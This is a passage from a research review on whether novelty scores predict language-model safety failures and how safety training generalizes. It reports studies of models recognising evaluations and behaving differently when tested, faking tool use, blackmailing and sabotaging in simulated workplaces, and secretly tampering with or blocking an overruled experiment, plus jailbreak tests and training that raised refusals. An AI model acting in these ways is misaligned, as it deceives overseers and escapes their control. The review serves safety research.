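The critic's uncertainty was more useful than the distance. It fell as Shithil and Liu trained the critic on more runs from the same problem area (20, then 100, then 200), so it behaved like a novelty score. In three-hour training sessions, the real robot averaged 32 unsafe events when only predicted risk could trigger recovery and 15 when uncertainty could trigger it too. Across the robot task and two simulated ones, using both signals led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Those figures imply that uncertainty alone led to about 11% more unsafe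 events than risk alone, so in these tasks novelty was more useful as an addition to predicted risk than as a replacement for it.

Distance sometimes tracks how badly an agent performs. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) changed the physics of a simulated walking figure whose controller had trained under normal conditions. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance in a separate vision model distinguished runs with a heavier torso from normal runs almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99). The next table shows the walker's total reward under four other changes, and how often a simpler distance rule classified its state as normal.

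| Change | Total reward | States classified as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Torso twice as heavy | 40 | 30% |
| Motor gear ratio cut to 0.3 | 63 | 46% |
| Friction cut to 0.2 | 935 | 98.9% |
| Damping doubled | 976 | 99.6% |

The detector gave the harmless changes low novelty scores and often gave the harmful ones high scores, which is what a developer would want. But a heavier torso doesn't look different in an image, so the detector probably responded to how the walker moved. A fallen walker looks unusual, so the score may have detected failures already under way, which is much less useful than predicting them. Low reward in a walking task also indicates a loss of competence rather than a safety violation.

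Zhao's main point is that detecting an unusual state doesn't show which of the controller's movements to correct, or by how much. When the torso was three or five times as heavy, extra networks trained to correct those movements raised the reward by only 5 to 8 points, from about 26.

A change that seems striking to people can have little effect on a robot's performance. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) reports that a robot's success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when researchers changed the height of the table, but stayed roughly the same when a person stood close to it. The paper's method uses edited images and anomaly detection to predict such drops without running the robot in each new setting.

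A score must rise before the failure to be useful as a warning. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They collected 3,180 runs and marked when each failure began. They trained a small network to predict failure from the robot model's activations, using only the part of each failed run before that moment, because training on later steps could teach the network to recognise failures that have already happened. On unseen tasks, their network improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

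Alarm thresholds set on familiar tasks were less reliable. Podolinsky and colleagues chose thresholds that were meant to keep false alarms below a set rate with high probability. On unseen tasks, the limit held in 40% to 86% of the trials in which their method had certified a threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for other detectors. A monitor can therefore exceed its false-alarm limit in the unfamiliar situations it is meant for. Their network also learned from labelled failures, such as missed grasps, so it predicts failures rather than measuring novelty alone.

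Other detectors use distance directly. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance for each action token in the last layer of a robot model. On real robots, it detected task failures about as well on average as two novelty detectors that require extra training. *SAFE* (2025) includes distance-based methods as a comparison, and scores each situation by its distance to successful runs minus its distance to failed ones. This score is high when a situation resembles past failures more than past successes, but it is 0 for any situation equally far from both, whether slightly unfamiliar or completely new.

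Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to separate harmless novelty from failure without any examples of failure. They object that pure novelty detectors raise an alarm in every new situation, including those the robot can handle. Their method, FIPER, raises one only if two scores are both high over a short period:

- **Unfamiliar observations.** A network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. It copies badly on observations unlike those, so its error serves as a novelty score.
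- **Uncertain actions.** The robot's controller generates many possible next movements. The score is high when these are widely scattered instead of concentrated on a few clear options.

In five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted task failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods. It raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high, which reduces false alarms, whereas Shithil and Liu's robot switches to recovery when either of its two signals is high. Requiring both is risky for safety failures, because an agent can do the wrong thing confidently. The mouse that has learned to run to the corner would do so confidently, so FIPER would raise no alarm no matter how new the maze was.

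## How to test whether a novelty score predicts safety failures

A novelty score works as a warning only if it is higher for inputs on which safety training fails than for equally unusual inputs that the model handles well. Few of the experiments described so far could check this, because most compared failures on unusual inputs with successes on ordinary ones. A proper test needs both failures and successes for each kind of unusual input.

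### Setting up the test

A developer could run the test in six steps:

1. Fix the reference set and the other details of each score, such as the layer and the distance formula.
2. Collect queries that differ from the reference set in several ways: language, style, topic, available tools and stakes.
3. Compute every score and store it before anyone sees how the model responds.
4. Run the model several times on each query, and label safety failures separately from failures of ability.
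5. Measure how well each score predicts safety failures within each kind of shift, then across all of them.
6. Compare the results with simple baselines: the length of the prompt, the model's confidence, and a classifier trained to recognise harmful content.

Steps 1 and 3 keep the developer from picking a score that happens to fit the results. Three reference sets, five layers and four formulas give 60 possible scores. Even if none predicts anything, about three will pass a 5% significance test by chance. When Feng and colleagues added novelty scores to their safety monitor, they chose the weights using only familiar kinds of conversation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts of how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave before looking at the results from real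 use.

With agents, information about the outcome can leak into a score. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published method that predicts failure from the first quarter of an agent's run. Its AUROC was 0.630, but you can't tell where the first quarter ends until the run is over. When the method used a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run, its AUROC fell to 0.566.

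Responses are hard to label, and the choice of labelling method can decide whether an experiment finds an effect. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a refusal detector and a harm classifier disagreed on 11% of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. Most of those responses contained no standard refusal but were rated safe. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how 35 open models' compliance with harmful requests changed under four framings. Labelling with a keyword rule gave one significant change among the 140 combinations of model and framing, while using a language model as the judge gave 21.

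A garbled reply to a harmful request in Swahili isn't a safety failure if the model can't write Swahili, even if the reply contains no refusal. To check for this, a tester can send a harmless request of the same kind and see whether the model answers it competently. For an agent, the developer can state the safety rule in the prompt. If the agent then follows the rule, a lack of ability probably didn't cause its earlier failure.

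Including harmless requests in the test set can also make a baseline look too good. Only harmful requests can lead to harmful compliance, so a classifier that merely recognises harmful requests will seem to predict failures well. A more demanding test compares the harmful requests that the model refused with those it carried out.

### Why pooled results mislead

Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests in English and 1,000 in Swahili, and the model complies with 10 of the English ones and 100 of the Swahili ones. Suppose also that a novelty score is 0 for every English request and 1 for every Swahili request. Over the whole test, the score's AUROC for predicting failure is 0.72. Within either language, its AUROC is 0.5 because every request has the same score.

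Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the pooled result into two parts:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross.

AUROC compares each failure with each success, and w is the share of these pairs in which both come from the same group. A_within is the AUROC for those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC for pairs from different groups. In the example, w is 0.48, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 0.92. With many small groups, w is close to zero, so the pooled AUROC barely depends on the comparisons within groups.

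They applied this to software agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. At most 0.07% of the pairs compared two attempts at the same task by the same model. For 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, they built a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task, with no information from the current run. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945, and its AUROC within a task was exactly 0.5. A predictor based on the first five turns of the run had an AUROC of 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within a task.

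On another set of runs, three simple measures of the run's length so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best classifier trained on the model's activations, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within a task, the AUROC for length was 0.50, which is chance. Without this length baseline, a researcher could have taken the classifier's pooled AUROC as evidence that the activations signaled a coming failure.

These agents failed to complete tasks, which is different from behaving unsafely. Their failures were also harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. If safety failures follow the same pattern, a score that works on a small research model may not work on the model a company deploys.

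Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found a similar weakness in predictors of whether a program works. The predictors transferred fairly well from one set of programming problems to another, largely because they detected problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different solutions to the same problem.

A pooled result can still help a developer decide where to add safety training, because that decision depends on which kinds of input fail most often. But an alarm that stops individual requests or runs has to predict failures within each kind.

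### How many failures an alarm catches

Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries cause a safety failure. A novelty score flags 500 queries, including 40 of the failures.

| | Safety failure | No safety failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,440 | 9,500 |

Recall, the share of failures caught, is 40/100 = 40%. Precision, the share of flagged queries that are failures, is 40/500 = 8%. Flagging 500 queries at random would catch five failures on average, so flagging by score catches eight times as many. But the failure rate among unflagged queries is still 60/9,500 = 0.63%, compared with 1% among all queries. A developer who treated unflagged queries as safe would miss 60 of the 100 failures.

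Precision falls sharply when failures are rarer. The score in the example flags 4.6% of the queries that don't fail. If the failure rate were one in 10,000 and nothing else changed, precision would fall to 0.09%, and reviewers would read about 1,160 flagged queries for each failure they found. AUROC would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Researchers often include a higher share of failures in test sets than occurs in real use, so they should recalculate precision for the rate they expect there.

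Recall estimates are also uncertain when there are few failures. If a score catches 40 of 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 31% to 50%. If those failures were spread evenly over five kinds of shift, and the score caught 8 of the 20 in one kind, the interval for that kind would run from 22% to 61%, which is too wide to distinguish most of the novelty scores from one another.

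An alarm can also stop working even if it still ranks inputs well, because all the scores can move past the threshold together. Lee and colleagues found this with a detector of harmful prompts after further training changed the models whose activations it used. The farther the detector's scores moved, the less accurate its fixed threshold was (rank correlation −0.80), even though AUROC often remained high. Here a measure of shift did track a failure, but the prompts stayed the same while the models changed, and the failure was in the detector's threshold.

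### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would in real use. The ability to recognise evaluations, called evaluation awareness, is the main confound when testing whether novelty predicts safety failures. Unusual scenarios are often invented, so a model may behave well in them only because it noticed it was being tested.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary queries and 10% of unusual ones when it treats them as real, and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the ordinary queries and 95% of the unusual ones as tests, the measured failure rates will be 0.8% for ordinary queries and 0.5% for unusual ones. If a novelty score correctly identified the unusual queries, high scores would seem to predict slightly fewer failures, although those queries are ten times as risky in real use.

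Current models can recognise most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each of six groups of evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have done so while taking it, so these figures probably overstate how often recognition affects behaviour.

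Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it recognised a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program uses, more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of evaluation from one model's reasoning, it still added the hints seven percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

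Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test makes models safer. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a 2025 experiment in which suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention evaluation less and misbehave more. But in a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, adding or removing such mentions had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Recognition can also coincide with more failures. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3 32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated it as a test of its limits.

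Recognition doesn't simply rise with novelty either. The review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that some of Anthropic's test scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 were very similar to ones used in training. On those scenarios, the share of responses that mentioned evaluation rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training. Familiar tests can therefore be easy to recognise, which would make unusual queries look riskier by comparison and the novelty score look more predictive than it is. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that recognition depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is, so unusual queries may also be recognisable if their tasks seem implausible.

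A developer can partly control for this by estimating how often the model recognises each query as a test, then comparing queries with similar rates. The estimate should not depend on format alone. Nayan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.676 on a standard set of conversations, but only 0.508 when they varied format and purpose independently. They also found that small changes in wording affect safety directly. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%.

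Replaying real conversations avoids many of the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues took the start of a conversation from an earlier deployment and had another model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of its own replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real use. Agents are harder to replay, since their tools depend on files and services that may have changed. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model, asked to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one, chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

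Replay covers only what people have already asked, which is a drawback for studying novelty. To create new inputs, a developer could change one feature of a real conversation at a time, such as its language or the value of the files an agent can delete, and check that each change doesn't make the conversation easier to recognise as a test.

### Forecasting how often a model will fail

Several recent studies forecast failure rates before deployment, although none of them uses a novelty score for individual queries. Williams and colleagues used replayed conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but no better on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest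 error was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less from changes in what users asked. Still, forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. This may be because less representative data give worse forecasts, but the researchers did not measure how much either set differed from the conversations GPT-5.4 later received.

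*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies failures too rare to appear in an evaluation. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about 100 such prompts. The forecasting method it examines gives every test input a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response. The method then fits a line to the highest scores on a suitable scale and extends it to estimate the highest score in deployment.

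The forecast can fail badly when deployment includes a kind of input that the evaluation lacked. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grid layouts contained many traps. An evaluation of 96 layouts usually included none with many traps, but a deployment of 1,920 included about three. In another experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. When the evaluation used only the mildest family of prompts and deployment used the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models tested.

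Schwarzer and Niekum then fine-tuned the models to make the forecasts more accurate, which cut the squared error by a factor of 14 for the agent and about 60 for the password game. The improvement was nearly as large when the prompt families differed. But that training used samples from the deployment families, so the experiment doesn't test a shift that nobody anticipated.

They also prove that two distributions can be as close as you like by two standard measures and still have very different worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A kind of input that makes up one in a million queries hardly affects the distance between two datasets, but it would appear about 1,000 times in a billion queries. So a small average distance between test and deployment data doesn't rule out rare failures.

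Other methods estimate a model's accuracy on a new dataset without knowing the right answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for image classifiers by comparing a classifier's predictions with a blend of those predictions and the output of a more broadly trained model. The estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, against 6.72 for the next best method. Estimates with errors that large would be useless for a safety failure rate of 1%, and an estimate for a whole dataset doesn't identify the queries that will fail. For language models, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that such estimates can also be wrong when the shift involves something the model can't learn from the text.

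### Comparing definitions on the same failures

Feng and colleagues come closest to comparing several definitions of novelty on the same safety failures. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they tested perplexity under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations and an ensemble of five monitors, which should disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble's score for each input was the highest of the five monitors' scores. The table adds these results to the earlier ones for the Gemma 2 9B monitor, at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

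| Method | Misbehaviour caught, average of seven unfamiliar kinds | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 31.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Highest of five monitors | 29.5% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Monitor and perplexity | 36.3% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Monitor and Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Monitor, perplexity and distance | 39.2% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

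The ensemble didn't help because its members' scores were highly correlated. Perplexity added nearly as much as distance, with far fewer false alarms in Swahili. Adding perplexity caught extreme flattery more often (58.6%, against 53.8% with distance), since many of the words are unusual. Adding distance caught hidden tool use more often (8.5%, against 0.1% with perplexity), since perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, which dilutes a few odd tokens.

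The scores supplemented a monitor that already judged safety, so the table doesn't show how well perplexity or distance alone would predict failures. The seven sets also lack matching examples of good behaviour.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compares inputs within each dataset by how much a model's scores disagree when the instructions are reworded. Seven models classified inputs as safe or unsafe under many rewordings. For all seven, on both datasets, the inputs whose scores varied most had more errors than those whose scores varied least. But simple measures of the model's confidence were more often better at choosing which inputs the model should decline to classify. The study also measured labelling errors, not harmful behaviour by the models themselves.

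Campos and colleagues compared several signals, including confidence, on the same errors in judging code. When the programming language changed, the best signal for Qwen3-Coder was a classifier that used only the part of the activations that controls the model's verdict. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher than confidence's. The advantage was not consistent for a second model or when the set of problems changed, so outperforming confidence under one kind of shift is weak evidence that a signal will do so under another.

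No study yet seems to compare how well hull distance, depth, density, distance in representations and disagreement predict the same model's safety failures. Feng and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point if someone added matching examples of good behaviour, such as jailbreak prompts that the model refused and conversations in which it reported that a tool had failed.

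## What happens to safety training at increasing distance from its data

In several recent experiments, researchers trained a model in one setting, then tested it in others they considered less similar. None of the experiments tested a novelty score, but a useful score would have to predict their results. Some effects of training disappeared in settings only slightly different from the training data, while others appeared in tests that looked nothing like it.

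### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they added invented news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. For another, they added documents in which the AI behaves badly. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

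The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action. In one question, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. Articles about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the invented documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they were farther from the training data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

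| Training text | Article questions (near) | Textbook questions (farther) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the article questions and 34 on the farther textbook questions, so the benefit hardly faded with distance. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a smaller effect, which vanished on the textbook questions. But both sets of questions had the same two-choice format, so the textbook questions weren't very far away. The benefit also remained after safety training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions,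 compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested the same documents at greater distances. They used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

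On the two-choice questions, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did worst. The gap between them was smaller than in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions. These two copies scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. Of the other two, the first copy did better on a blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and to cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

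Korbak and colleagues conclude that the effect fades with distance from the documents. The results fit that explanation, but the tests also differ in format, length and grading, any of which could have hidden an effect. On the chat tests, both copies that trained on documents scored at least as well as the copy that skipped them. The researchers suggest that documents about alignment make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. If so, some effect of the training carried over to chat, but the difference between the effects of good and bad examples disappeared.

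Similarity of subject doesn't fully explain the pattern either. The documents depicting good behavior helped on the blackmail test, which concerns an AI facing replacement, a subject close to that of the documents. But they had no consistent effect on the agent tests of secret rule-breaking, which were also close in subject. The researchers add that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of document might work better.

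### Training on scenarios like the test

A developer who knows which test a model fails can train it on very similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional dilemmas in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas (30 million tokens), keeping only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%.

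Training on better responses to the same kind of dilemma helped much more. The researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to work openly and within established rules, generated new responses, and deleted the instructions before training. In the new responses, the model more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. Misaligned behaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers increased the data to 85 million tokens.

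A dataset much less like the test did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In its conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no opportunity to blackmail anyone itself. Claude drafted each response, compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (the document that describes how Claude should behave) and rewrote it. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

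This is a problem for novelty scores. The rewriting step changed the responses but not the users' questions, so a score that compares test prompts with training prompts would be the same for both versions of the dataset, even though one version led to 19 times as much misbehaviour. To reflect the difference, a score would have to use the training responses or the activations of the trained models, which those responses helped shape.

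Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit that covered situations unlike the training dilemmas. Training on the near scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in those situations, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A good result on the original test was therefore weaker evidence of safety after near training. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training was broader. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is less convincing than the controlled experiment.

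In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The effect of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, whereas the documents in the OpenAI experiment had little consistent effect on distant tests. Kutasov and colleagues' documents explained the principles that Claude is supposed to follow, and the later training rewarded harmlessness. Either difference could explain why their documents worked better, but no experiment has tested the two separately.

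Models that did well on the original dilemmas could still fail in new ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in other simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would stop a model from saying it withdraws its consent, and the team overrules the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a failure rate of 0% on the original dilemmas, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, but told the team. The researchers refined the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so the model's result is not an estimate of how often it would do this in ordinary use.

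The new scenario resembles the old ones on the surface, since the agent again reads a company's internal messages and disagrees with a decision. But the agent is now protecting another model's welfare instead of itself or its own goal. Training a model to weigh ethical considerations might even encourage it to intervene in this scenario, although Lynch and colleagues did not test that.

### Explaining the reasons behind the examples

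In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that when training examples fit several principles, documents the model trained on earlier can influence which one it learns. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of the preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

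The cheese examples don't determine what a model should say about art or politics, so by the disagreement definition those questions are new. But comparing runs with different random seeds would probably not reveal this if every run used the same documents.

Li and colleagues then used the method on a safety problem. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents discussing a specification, a written description of how a model should behave, and then on simple conversations with one question and one answer. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. In the test, an agent that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

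| Training | Misaligned behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The training conversations had no tools, long documents or threats to the model, so on the surface they were far from the test. But the specification dealt directly with the motives the test was designed to provoke. The result shows that reasons learned in simple conversations can guide an agent's actions, but not that they do so in dilemmas the specification didn't anticipate. The documents also became less necessary as the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on more conversations with written reasoning, and with up to 80,000 of them, misbehaviour approached zero without the documents.

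The researchers also compared three specifications. The first contained only five rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, added detailed subrules instead. Both additions reduced misbehaviour in new situations, but the reasons were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the reasons cut such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while the subrules cut it to 12%.

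Li and colleagues found that documents alone were much less effective than documents followed by examples of good behaviour. The lack of such examples may be one reason for the weak results in the OpenAI experiment. It can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues' documents reduced blackmail even when only generic chat training followed.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash. Its examples were single requests for difficult advice, and it chose four tests that each differed from them in at least one stated way:

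- A client with increasingly severe delusions tries to get the model, acting as a therapist, to agree with them over many turns.
- An agent with tools has a strong incentive to break a rule in order to meet a target.
- An agent that reads emails faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict with its goal.
- An automated auditor adapts its pressure over five turns to make the model abandon a trait.

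Training on the advice conversations improved all four results, by amounts the team calls mild to significant, and training on documents improved most of them. Listing the differences makes the distance claim easier to check, but it doesn't show which test is farthest away. The team used the automated auditor to improve its method, so that test was not fully independent of the training.

Training can also generalize too broadly. Google DeepMind wrote training examples in which the model asks for clarification of ambiguous requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?"

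### The same conversations with a different reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues studied whether rewarding good behaviour in a few areas improves it in others. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations designed to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on standard data alone.

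The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not used in training. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

To increase the distance, the researchers trained another model using only health conversations for the 5%. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers instead excluded health and science from the trait data, the model still improved on health tests.

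The OpenAI midtraining documents had no consistent effect on some tests, including a similar coding test. Those documents included many scenarios about deceptive AI, which seem closer to cheating on a test than health advice does. So a novelty score based on topic would probably rank the two kinds of training data in the wrong order for this test. The experiments used different models and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

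The reward mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits significantly improved the model on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers used the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of them. As in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with rewritten advice, training on the same prompts led to different behaviour far from the training data.

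Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, and the comparison model refused 13.2%. On everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at requests that neither model refused, the trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user data, where evaluation awareness is less of a concern. The average gain on those 16 tests was 3.6 points, which suggests that artificial tests may overstate the benefit.

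The researchers acknowledge that how a model gives health advice and whether it cheats at coding may both depend on one tendency towards honesty, which would make the coding test less distant from health advice than it looks. They examined how scores on many alignment tests varied together across OpenAI models. The largest shared component explained 28% of the variation, while chance alone would usually produce between 15% and 21%. The tests therefore seem to have something in common, but most of the variation lies outside that component.

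### Trick questions and jailbreaks

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 72,000 trick questions from a Chinese online forum to make them more resistant to jailbreaks. The questions are mostly unrelated to safety. One asks whether staying up late makes a person's life longer, since it gives them more waking hours, and a good answer has to reject the premise. The researchers hoped that practice with such questions would help models notice a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request, which ordinary refusal training often fails to teach.

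They also trained models on 5,000 safety examples, none of them jailbreaks. Half were plainly harmful requests, and half were harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The table shows how often another model judged responses to jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak to be unsafe or controversial.

| Model | No extra training | Trick questions | Safety examples | Trick questions, then safety examples |
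|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

On these prompts, trick questions alone helped more than safety examples alone, but the safety examples helped more on another jailbreak set, Strata-Sword. Adding trick questions before the safety examples reduced failures for all three models on all three jailbreak sets, by 12 percentage points on average. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.8 to 2 points.

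The paper includes a theory of when such training should carry over. A jailbreak leaves the meaning of a request the same and changes its surface, such as its wording or framing. The theory bounds how far this surface change moves the model's representation on average. Combining several of the paper's terms into C gives

average movement ≤ ρ × (C cos α + L sin α).

Here ρ is the size of the surface change, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of surface variation that training covered. The angle is 0° if training covered the change completely and 90° if training covered none of it. C measures the model's remaining sensitivity to variation that training covered, and it falls as the model gets better at the trick questions. L is an upper bound on the model's sensitivity to variation that training did not cover.

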